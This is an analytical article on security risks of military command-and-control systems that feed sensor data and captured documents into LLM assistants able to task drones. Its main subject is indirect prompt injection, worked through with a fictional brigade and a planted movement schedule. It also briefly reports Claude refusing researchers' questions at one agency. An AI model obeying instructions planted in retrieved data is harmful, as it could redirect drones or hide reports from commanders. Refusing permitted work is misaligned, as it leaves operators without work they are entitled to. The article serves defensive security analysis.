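# Security risks of military command-and-control systems that use generative AI with drones and sensor data

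## How a language model is connected to sensors, databases and drones

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and systems that commanders use to understand a situation and direct their forces. Since 2023 armed forces and their contractors have been adding large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to the software that staff use for this work. An officer can type a question about the battlefield in ordinary English and get an answer that draws on intelligence reports, radar tracks and drone video. In some systems the officer can also type an order, which software turns into a task for a drone. The security problem arises because much of what the model reads comes from watching an enemy, who has some control over what there is to see.

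### Command, control and targeting

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), a briefing for members of the US Congress, breaks C2 into five questions: who commands, which forces, when, where, and how the decisions reach them. Sensors, computers and networks are part of the "how". Pentagon officials quoted in the briefing argue that a process that now takes days may have to take hours, minutes or even seconds in a future war. They propose connecting the sensors of every service in one network, with AI identifying targets and recommending weapons. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the same need as a complete, real-time picture of the battlespace. Some analysts doubt that such a network can stay secure and reliable under electronic attack. Their doubt is reasonable because Chinese and Russian strategists both plan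 to win partly by paralysing an opponent's command systems.

Mistakes in C2 do the most harm in targeting. Defense One (2026), following an account by the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes how the US military plans strikes. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places that nobody may strike, such as schools. A specialist matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises on consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders that units carry out. For a target that may drive away, the sequence is tighter: find it, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, engage, and assess the result. In both processes, the later steps depend on the earlier ones. The lawyer and the munitions specialist work from the target record, so if it is false, they can reach the wrong conclusions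 even when they work carefully.

In command-and-control systems, LLMs mostly do the reading and summarising that people would otherwise do. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), governments are considering using them to combine intelligence as it arrives, recommend courses of action and advise commanders. There can be few steps between these functions and a strike. Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, lets a user pick a detected target, compare available weapons and order the strike from one interface, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

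### What the model does and what the software around it does

An LLM produces text by predicting what follows the text it is given. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then on sample answers and people's preferences between answers. Because of this later training, it tends to carry out a request instead of continuing the passage. A vision-language model takes images as well as text and outputs text.

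Both kinds of model work only from their training and their context, so neither has a live view of the battlefield. The context is all the input a model receives before it answers. It consists of the designer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and anything other software adds. Retrieval fetches stored documents or records and puts them in the context.

The model can affect things outside the conversation only through tool calls, which are structured requests that other software carries out. *Tools*, part of the data company Palantir's documentation for its commercial platform, describes an "object query" tool that looks up records and an "action" tool that changes them. The designer chooses whether an action runs automatically or waits for the user to confirm.

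An agent is an LLM that works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes an agent that flies drones using a typical loop. A program sends the operator's request and a list of tools to the model, executes the calls that come back, adds the results to the context and repeats until the model's output marks the mission complete. In the paper's words, "the model's entire agency is to ask." This describes the mechanism accurately, but it is less reassuring when the surrounding program grants most requests.

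The Australian Army Research Centre's *Are Large Language Models Safe for Military Use?* points out that armies spent generations replacing loose talk with codes, fixed formats and set phrases, because ambiguity on a battlefield kills people. Programmers similarly developed programming languages to make instructions precise. An assistant that takes orders in everyday language is easy to use, but it brings back some of the ambiguity that both groups worked to remove.

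### The path from sensor to drone

A fictional brigade has its headquarters on one bank of a river. It gets information from camera drones, a ground radar, a team that intercepts radio traffic, patrols that send back written reports and captured papers, and a feed of local social media posts. One morning, an intelligence officer asks the staff's AI assistant which vehicles have moved near a certain bridge since dawn. After reading the answer, the officer tells the assistant to send a drone to look.

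Sensors first convert light, radio energy, sound and paper into video, radar returns, recordings and scanned pages. Anyone can add to the brigade's data at this step without a password, because the brigade itself seeks out and collects things like a truck parked in the open, a slogan on a wall or a voice on an unencrypted radio.

Detection software then reduces the recordings to short descriptions. A computer-vision model takes a video frame and returns a box around an object, with a label such as "truck". Speech recognition turns an intercept into a transcript. For paper documents, *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a method that combines character recognition with a captioning model, so that even a diagram becomes searchable text. Only developers and administrators can alter this software, but an enemy can choose what it processes.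 The conversion matters for security because it may turn words on a photographed sign into text in much the same form as a staff officer's note.

The results go into a shared database. Anduril, a US defence company, publishes the design of one such database layer, Lattice. Anduril's *Lattice SDK core concepts* describes two main kinds of record. An "entity" is anything in the world relevant to the operational picture, such as a ship or a drone, and a "task" is a command to a vehicle, a sensor or a crew. Anduril's *Entities overview* also counts a signal detection or a box drawn on an image as an entity. People and programs share the resulting map. User applications, sensor connections and background data services can all read from and write to the database, and Anduril's examples of data services include generative AI that summarises tracks. A language model in such a design can therefore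 write to the database as well as read from it.

In Lattice, the source that publishes an entity owns it, and other sources may not edit or delete it, according to the docs.rs page for *lattice-sdk 0.1.2*, a software package for connecting programs written in the Rust language to Lattice. This access rule cannot verify that the owner's data is correct, such as whether a tank reported by its camera is real.

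When the officer's question arrives, retrieval selects what the model will read. For records stored in tables, the assistant can write a database query, as Palantir's *AIP Analyst* does in the query language SQL. In the brigade's case, the query would return a table of vehicle records within some distance of the bridge and after a certain time. Reports and captured papers need semantic search. Software represents each passage as a long list of numbers, computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the question, then gives the model the *K* passages whose lists are closest to the question's, where the designer chooses *K*. Palantir's *Retrieval context* describes this kind of search running with every new message from the user. Administrators decide which collections the search covers. Within those collections, the search ranks passages by their similarity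 to the question, regardless of who wrote them, and similarity is a poor indicator of whether the writer was honest.

The same documentation describes an option in which the platform inserts text from a customer's own retrieval function into the system prompt, which also contains the designer's standing instructions. The documentation covers the commercial product, and how armed forces configure their versions is mostly not public.

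The model's context now contains material from the designer, the officer, and everybody who wrote, broadcast or staged something that the system retrieved. The model then generates text, which is either an answer or a tool call. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes many weaknesses of LLM applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel.

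Suppose the officer orders a look at the bridge. The model produces a tool call that names a function and fills in coordinates. DroneServer, the program Ramos Silva and Burke wrote to relay commands from the model to the aircraft, offers 98 such functions, and their descriptions take up about 22,000 tokens (word fragments) of every request. One function simply tells the model to wait. Without it, the researchers explain, an LLM tends to order a take-off and then immediately a flight to the destination, and the aircraft flies into the ground before it has gained height. The server treats the model as an "untrusted commander". Before passing on a command, it checks who is calling, what state the aircraft is in, how dangerous the command is, and whether the altitude, speed and position fall within set limits. A refusal or a result goes back into the model's context. These checks can catch an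 order to climb to an absurd height, but not wrong coordinates that fall within the limits, because the server cannot check which bridge the officer meant.

In a force with many drones, the next component is an orchestrator, which turns a commander's intent into tasks for particular vehicles. Anduril's *Tasks overview* lists the contents of such a task: a description, a full specification of objective and parameters, a version, and the names of the operator or connected software that created it and last changed it. Vehicles report which kinds of task they can perform, receive the tasks meant for them and send progress updates until the task succeeds or fails. The creator's name helps an investigator afterwards, but it would not show which passage in an assistant's context the destination came from.

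The autopilot is the last component. It receives commands, in most open-source drones through a protocol named MAVLink, and sends out motor signals and reports of position, battery and flight mode. Any ground station or onboard computer with access to that link can send commands. The autopilot corrects the aircraft's balance hundreds of times a second, while an LLM takes seconds to respond, so the model does not steer the aircraft directly. For long flights, DroneServer loads the whole route onto the autopilot. In one simulated test, which used a fixed script instead of a model, a 37.8-minute mission continued through a four-minute disconnection. Loading the route in advance is a sensible protection against a lost link, but it also means that disconnecting a misled assistant does not, by itself, bring back a drone that it has already sent.

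Once the drone reaches the bridge its camera is another sensor, and whatever the enemy has put there enters the path at the start.

### An enemy outside the network

The enemy in the example controls only part of what the brigade observes. It has no account on the brigade's network, no insider and no means of changing the software. NIST calls this "resource control", meaning that the attacker can modify only documents or other material that the model will take in while running. This is a weak attacker by the standards of computer security, but a good baseline because practically any wartime opponent can do this much. Keeping the network off the internet blocks outside connections but does not remove the threat, because the brigade's own patrol carries the captured papers in.

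Armies have long studied how to mislead a commander through the information that reaches him, a practice they call deception. The U.S. Army's field manual on deception (2019) uses the term "conduits" for the routes by which observations reach an enemy commander, including intelligence sensors, open sources and the news media. It divides the means of deception into physical (decoys and troop movements), technical (imitation radio networks and false electronic signatures) and administrative (documents and other written or pictorial material). The manual is written for American officers, but other armies can use the same methods. It defines a "filter" as any point on a conduit that aggregates, synthesises or biases information on its way to the decision maker. An LLM assistant fits this definition well, although the manual predates such assistants.

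An enemy can want three different things from such a filter.

The oldest aim is to make the target believe something false. For example, the assistant wrongly reports that no vehicles crossed, or that forty did, and the officer acts on the report. According to the manual, deception generally gets harder as the target gains more independent ways to check information. Command systems now draw on many of these, and CSIS reports that US Central Command's version of Maven used 179 data sources in 2024. The manual adds that a deceiver who corrupts several conduits at once is more convincing, and that a falsehood works best when it confirms what the target already expects.

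The enemy's second aim is to plant an order in text the model reads, so that the model does something nobody at headquarters asked for, such as sending the drone elsewhere or leaving certain records out of its answer. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. Classical deception had no real equivalent, because the channel that carried a lie to the commander could not act on its own, but an assistant with tools has some power to act. Extra sources also help less against a planted order than against a false report, which has to survive comparison with the radar, because the order may need to reach the model's context only once.

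The remaining aim is to make the assistant reveal what it has read, such as the brigade's own positions. An enemy outside the network needs a way to receive the answer, perhaps through a message that leaves the headquarters or a record shared with a less secure partner. The drone's flight path could also reveal a little, since anyone who sees where it flies learns what interests the brigade. NIST lists a further goal of making a system unavailable to its users, which an enemy can also pursue by older means such as jamming.

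In the example, a single document gives the enemy its opportunity. Soldiers withdrawing from the far bank leave a folder in an abandoned truck. It contains what appears to be a movement schedule that mentions the bridge by name. A patrol finds the folder, a clerk scans it, and software translates and indexes the text along with several hundred genuine papers. An experienced analyst might wonder why it was so easy to find. The Army manual warns deception planners about this suspicion and cites a case from 1940, when Belgian authorities dismissed real German attack plans, taken from officers after a forced landing, because the find seemed too lucky to be true. A search that ranks passages by similarity does not consider whether a find is suspiciously easy, so it won't reject a real document for that reason, but it won't catch a planted one either. The schedule concerns vehicles, a bridge and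 this morning, so it ranks near the top of the results. The officer sees a short answer and, below it, an offer to send the drone.

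## What contractors have proposed and what is in use

The brigade and its assistant are fictional, but Palantir showed a similar system in a 2023 sales video. Since then, the US military has added LLMs to its main targeting platform and used the platform in a war. Public accounts often fail to distinguish between what a company has demonstrated, what a government has paid for and what soldiers use, so this section states the status of each system.

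### Palantir's 2023 demonstration

The video advertised Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), software for running LLMs on an organisation's private network. Vice's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars* describes the scenario, in which an operator monitoring eastern Europe receives an alert that an enemy is massing equipment near friendly forces. The operator asks a chat assistant for details, then asks which enemy units are in the region, and the model suggests a likely formation. When the operator asks for better pictures, the software launches an MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone that can carry weapons, and the images show a T-80 tank.

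The operator then asks what to do about it, in the same chat window used to question intelligence and task a drone. AIP generates three options for attacking the tank, using an F-16 fighter, long-range artillery or Javelin anti-tank missiles, and sends them up the chain of command. It also reports whether nearby troops have enough Javelins and organises the jamming of enemy communications.

Suggesting the formation is the least certain step, because the model uses the equipment a sensor has detected to infer units that no sensor has detected. Sending a drone to check is sensible, although a good decoy could fool the drone too.

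Palantir spent about half the video on guardrails. AIP would run on classified networks and on devices in the field. Its users would control what each model could see and do, and the software would keep a secure record of operators' actions. Access limits reduce the damage a misled model can do, but they cannot show whether a record is true, and neither can the ownership rule in Lattice. Vice objected that the human in the scenario does little more than ask the chatbot what to do and approve the answer.

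The video was a demonstration, and CSIS describes its scenario as an illustration of capabilities that Palantir planned to build. The models in the video, such as FLAN-T5 XL and Dolly-v2-12b, were small, open and far weaker than those of 2026, so it is poor evidence of how well such an assistant would answer today.

### Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to military users, when drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that came out of the project, puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map.

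In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend the Maven platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By March 2026 every combatant command used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

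The number of Maven users is less certain. It was reportedly more than 20,000 in May 2025, and Palantir says it has doubled every six months. The figure of roughly 80,000 that CSIS published in 2026 is an extrapolation from Palantir's growth claim, assuming two further doublings. Nobody has published a total count. The Marine Corps has given a firmer number for its own service, about 5,500 users in a single month in mid-2026, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*.

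That October the Marines opened the platform to units at every level. Until then only selected units had access, and only through the military's secret network. A source quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* expects the new licence to cover unclassified, secret and top secret versions. The Marines have also replaced manual filing of situation reports with a Maven application, so more of the platform's users now add information to it.

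Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). This helps analysts a great deal. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that his staff once spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. But analysts who carried printouts between terminals could notice when two sources disagreed, and they may have fewer chances to do so if one platform now reconciles the sources first.

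CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation that names three LLM tools in Maven. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to an organisation's information and tools, and Maven Logic lets people build and release LLM functions without writing code. Users may upload captured documents to any tool that accepts uploads, and the published description of these three does not cover how they handle text of doubtful origin.

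Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, has said that the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. He said they can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. In March 2026 Palantir demonstrated this with other companies' software. In one example, an outside AI system sent detections to Maven, where AIP agents could answer questions about them. In another, drone sensors supplied the detections and an agent recommended next steps. These vendor demonstrations do not establish that any unit works this way, but they show that Palantir intends an agent's context to include the output of detectors that Palantir did not build and whose error rates it may not know.

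Another function, Machine-Assisted Disclosure, helps officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies, and automatically sends releasable products to partner networks. The documentation describes only its library of disclosure policy as LLM-powered. A sharing system like this gives information a legitimate route out of a headquarters, and an enemy trying to steal secrets would need a way to get them out.

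### Use in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before the platform existed. Pentagon officials put the total at more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Maven's use in combat is therefore confirmed, and the pace leaves people little time for checking. The totals do not separate the LLMs' contribution from that of the older software.

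The same officials say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading that much would take 25,000 people an eight-hour day. Software therefore selects what the staff will see, and no one will read most of the text that shapes its output.

On 9 March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered Maven to become a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. His memo also moved the platform to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. In November the Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office without changing its mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for managing strikes. Palantir software is also part of the Army's new command network. In 2025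 an Army memo rated an early version of that network a very high security risk.

### How much the language model matters

An anonymous NGA official told the journalist Katrina Manson that Maven's LLMs made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Former officials and contractors told the BBC that the Pentagon's staff saw Anthropic's Claude as a critical tool for sorting information and used it in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, an account of the same report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, adds that data from Maven went to Claude and other LLMs, which helped to identify possible targets, and that the technology helped analysts prepare one-page reports for their superiors.

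Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* presents the opposing view, that Claude was an add-on. Maven's software for combining data and assessing damage is older than any LLM, and AIP offered other models before Claude reached classified networks. The article also agrees with the journalist Shashank Joshi that Claude did not recommend targets directly. It says Claude coordinated Maven's other parts and gave the operator a simpler way to use them.

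Maven's software predates its use of an LLM, which shows that it can run without one. This is weaker evidence about how much staff came to depend on the LLM once they had it. The two accounts conflict on whether Claude helped to pick targets. One relies on unnamed sources and the other on a journalist's summary, so the question remains open.

People draw opposite lessons from Claude's removal from Maven in 2026. The Pentagon overran its own six-month deadline by more than a month. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former defence official, takes the delay as a sign that such models are hard to remove once they are in use. Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, says the replacement had no operational impact. Palantir markets models as interchangeable, which is a reason to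 discount his remark a little. Both could be right, since a model can be hard to replace and still have a good substitute.

Where the LLM is used in the process matters more for security than how much it speeds the process up. If an LLM drafts the page that a superior reads, a false statement on that page can influence the superior's decision, even when older software found the target.

The worst known error of the war may not have involved an LLM. A US Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 175 people, by Defense One's count. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base and was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change and left the school in its database as a target. Bloomberg later reported that Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's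 AI. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Sankar disputes this and thinks human error is more likely. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played a part. Whatever the final report concludes, the outdated record passed through every later step without enemy interference, which is what an attacker able to plant a false record would want.

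### Assistants and agents for the rest of the Pentagon

Unlike Maven, which is a specialised platform, GenAI.mil is a general web portal through which the Pentagon offers commercial chat assistants to its three million staff. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal is in everyday use, mostly for paperwork. Its version of ChatGPT, for instance, supports unclassified work on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

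On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a more ambitious AI strategy. In it, the Department of War (2026), the government's name for the Pentagon since 2025, promises leading models to all staff "at all classification levels". The portal has not yet reached that goal because its three assistants are cleared only for sensitive but unclassified data.

GenAI.mil also lets people without programming skills build agents. These agents can use various data sources and be shared between teams, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. Army Captain Ryan Hetrick leads a task force that works with units to build agents on GenAI.mil and Maven. He told a conference that one agent cut a cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Another writes spot reports, which are short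 accounts of something just observed, in 90 seconds instead of about 20 minutes. The savings are believable because much staff work consists of moving text from one form to another, but Hetrick gave no error rates.

Agent Network, one of seven "pace-setting" projects in the January strategy, is the project closest to the battlefield. The strategy describes it as AI for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The Pentagon described the project more cautiously at its launch in June. Agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but will not select or strike targets by themselves, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The named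 contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company that makes software for coordinating agents. The first uses include predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The programme also has partner commands, but the Pentagon has yet to report results from it.

An agent that scans continuously may read a planted document without a user asking it anything, whereas the brigade's assistant read the captured schedule only after an officer asked about the bridge. The first thing a commander sees may be the list of options that the scanning agent produced.

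Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports some doubts about the project. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that an LLM must sometimes get the answer wrong on a hard enough task, because it performs a limited number of operations for each token it produces. He bases this on the time-hierarchy theorem, a result in computer science which implies that some problems need more computing steps than others, however clever the program. The argument is weaker for agents, which can produce many tokens and pass calculations to other software. It also doesn't address the security problem of false records.

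Many offices are now deploying agents, and a Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network thinks governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Without knowing which agents it has, an organisation cannot tell which ones read material from outside.

Scale AI, which made its name preparing training data, competes with Palantir in this market. In May 2023 it announced Donovan, an assistant that lets staff query large collections of documents, and said that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps would have it on a classified network. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, gave Scale a prototype contract for Thunderforge. This project, in which Anduril and Microsoft are partners, is meant to give planners at the Indo-Pacific and European commands agents that help draft plans and test them in simulations. A prototype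 contract pays for a trial, so the award by itself does not show that either command plans its operations this way.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and until 2026 Claude powered Maven's LLM tools. While renegotiating a 2025 contract with Anthropic, the Pentagon asked for the right to "any lawful use" of Claude, wording that the January strategy requires in all Pentagon AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk and stop using its products within six months.

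The formal decision of 3 March relied on two laws, and courts have reached opposite results under them. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic under one law in August, calling the designation unlawful retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the court found it reasonable to fear a refusal during active operations. The court did not require hostile intent by the company.

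Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, given its record in earlier cases where its panels had favoured the executive.

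The Pentagon said on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to Sankar, it now relies on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and on open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which a customer can download and run on its own machines. The lawsuits concern what a supplier might do with its own model. Separately, an enemy could attack a model through the data it processes, and the new models are exposed to this risk just as Claude was. They may resist such attacks better or worse than Claude did, so any tests of Claude's resistance to planted instructions would need to be repeated on each new model.

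### Systems outside the United States

NATO also bought Maven in 2025 for its military headquarters in Europe and declared it fully ready for operations in June 2026, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, which draws on Reuters. Some allies use Maven to share intelligence with Washington, so a false report that one member accepts could reach others through a channel they trust.

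Less is public about other countries' military use of LLMs than about their use of AI in general. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a version of Meta's open Llama model that they had adapted for military questions. Their research paper is not evidence that the system was fielded. Ukraine's Delta, a shared digital map that combines drone video with reports from the front, has been used heavily in combat for years. Its best-known AI uses computer vision rather than an LLM to find vehicles in video. In 2025 the British Army tested ASGARD, a network that connects sensors, AI software and weapons, in Estonia. Descriptions of such targeting networks do not show whether an LLM processes the sensor data.

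Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces. In April the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying it because he considered it unthinkable for a private company's employees to have access to a national military database. The US Marine Corps describes its Maven as owned by the government and operated by contractors. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, says each customer decides whether Palantir staff take part, that the software can run without them, and that neither the company nor the US government can switch it off remotely.

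## How hostile text becomes an instruction

Besides a false movement schedule, the folder from the abandoned truck may contain a sentence meant for the software, such as an order to send the drone somewhere else. If the assistant acts on that sentence, the enemy has carried out a prompt injection.

### One sequence of text

Before the assistant answers, ordinary software joins three pieces of text into one long sequence: the standing instructions (*s*), the officer's request (*u*) and the retrieved data (*d*). The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. If the finished output *y* consists of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, then

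*p*(*y* | *s*, *u*, *d*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *s*, *u*, *d*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *s*, *u*, *d*, *y*₁) × …

where the vertical bar means "given". All three pieces stand on the same side of the bar. Any of them can raise or lower the probability of any output, including a tool call that launches a drone, and nothing in the formula forces the model to treat *d* only as data.

Chat software places special markers between the designer's instructions, the user's instructions and retrieved text, and training rewards the model for giving them priority in that order. But the markers are tokens too, and the model's response to them is a tendency learned from examples, with no separate software to enforce the ranking.

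A summary of captured papers has to depend on the papers, so the designer cannot stop the data from influencing the output altogether. The designer wants the data to change what the answer says about vehicles, but not which job the model does. For a simple question, this condition is *p*(*a* | *s*, *u*, *d*) = *p*(*a* | *s*, *u*), where *a* is the model's choice of tool, *s* is the system prompt, *u* is the user's request and *d* is the data. An agent sometimes has to violate this condition to do legitimate work. If an officer has told it to send a drone if anything has crossed the bridge, its choice of tool must depend on the data. The model must therefore distinguish a fact that triggers the officer's task from an instruction embedded in the data, and it does so by the same next-token prediction that the attacker is trying to influence.

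Malicious instructions are harder to filter out of military data than office data because captured papers and intercepted radio traffic are full of genuine orders, such as "move at six" or "hold the crossing." An AI translator has to reproduce these orders without obeying them, so a filter that removed every imperative would discard much of the intelligence.

Security researchers coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, when they were mostly thinking of attacks by users typing into the prompt window. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, the form that threatens the brigade. They showed that an attacker without direct access to the system can plant instructions in material it is likely to retrieve, and they demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which read web pages.

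### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers have faced a similar problem in SQL injection. A carelessly written website builds its database query by pasting a visitor's input into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, and so read or alter the stored data. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the command's structure from that. The program sends the name separately, and the database treats it only as a value, so it doesn't run any SQL the name contains.

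A parameterised query keeps data separate from instructions, but an LLM does not. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that inside the model there is only ever a next token. Developers can train models to prioritise instructions, mark which passages are data or try to detect attacks, but all of these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

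David C prefers to compare an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls an LLM "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore estimate the harm of a successful injection as if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. In the brigade's case, that means an enemy soldier at a keyboard with permission to search the records and task a drone. If the headquarters could not tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation, David C suggests that the job may be unsuitable for an LLM.

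The NCSC argument shows that today's LLMs come with no guarantee against following hostile instructions, but not that attacks will often succeed. Staff officers also lack an equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps instructions separate from data, and armies employ them because they are seldom fooled by a note telling them to ignore their commander. A model that failed rarely enough could be acceptable for many purposes. Only measurement can show how rare the failures are and how many chances the enemy gets.

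### Freestone's case against natural language

Freestone (2026), in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, traces the problem further back, to language itself. The study is an Australian Army occasional paper, but the views are his own, not the Army's. Drawing on biology, he defines communication as an attempt to control another creature's behaviour without force. How honest the signals are depends on whether the two sides share interests. Bees have little reason to deceive their sisters when they dance to show them where pollen is, but a threatened cat raises its fur to look bigger because showing its true size would put it at a disadvantage. People use the same language with relatives, allies and rivals, so Freestone expects human language to suit a mixture of honesty and deceit.

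Human language also leaves much unsaid. Listeners work out who "she" is, or which bridge "the bridge" is, from the setting and what both sides already know. People design programming languages for machines that carry out whatever they are told. Each expression has one meaning, and the programmer must state everything the computer needs. Military language falls between the two, because fixed formats remove some ambiguity and shared training supplies much of the missing context. Freestone cites the charge of the Light Brigade as a case where a vague order led to disaster. He also describes efforts to create a "battle management language" for both soldiers and machines, and reports that none yet serves both.

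He concludes from this that natural language is a poor way to command machines, and that better models will not help enough because they will still take commands in natural language. An agent takes orders in the language people use with each other, but it lacks their natural defences against being deceived.

Freestone's argument explains misunderstanding better than it explains prompt injection. When an assistant turns "have a look at the bridge" into a function name and a pair of coordinates, it has to guess whatever the officer left out, and the guess can be fluent but wrong. But SQL is an unambiguous language, and attackers injected commands into SQL databases for decades. Those attacks worked because programs mixed commands with data, and the same mixing would let a clear planted order reach an LLM. Freestone discusses this mixing but treats it as another weakness of natural language,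 when it is a separate fault. The difference affects how an army should defend against injection. He recommends that users write their requests in structured formats where practical, which makes *u* clearer but does not change *d*, which contains the enemy's sentence.

Freestone's premise that language evolved partly for deceit is also open to doubt. As he notes, some ambiguity exists because it is efficient, since speakers who share a context can reuse a small set of short words. Close allies would want that too, so ambiguity alone is weak evidence for the premise. The practical conclusion holds without it, because an officer's short phrase can mislead a machine regardless of why people came to speak that way.

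### Are summarising, querying and translating safe?

Freestone recommends that the Army restrict LLMs to low-stakes, non-operational work, such as summarising documents, translating, and querying internal databases. He would keep agents out of command-and-control systems and require a person to approve any output that leads to action outside the software. He claims only that errors in the permitted tasks have relatively small consequences, at least at first.

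Hostile text can enter through all three tasks because each involves reading. The brigade used its software to translate the captured folder, its assistant queried a database that contained the translation, and the officer received a summary. None of these tasks would have kept the planted sentence out of the model's context. A successful injection could make the translation omit a paragraph or make the summary report that the road is empty.

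Giving a summariser no tools reduces the harm an injection can do, in line with the NCSC's advice to judge an injection by the tools within its reach. An enemy who takes control of the summariser can put a false sentence on a screen but cannot launch a drone. The enemy can still pursue the older aim of making an officer believe something untrue, and a planted instruction is more flexible for this purpose than a forged schedule. A forged schedule has to be plausible, but an enemy can also instruct the model to leave a genuine report out of its answer. An officer who reads only the answer then has nothing implausible to notice.

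Freestone considers sorting information by importance an acceptable job for an agent, because a compromised agent could at worst miss something important or promote something trivial. That risk may be acceptable in an office, but missing something important is one of the worst things that can happen in an intelligence section.

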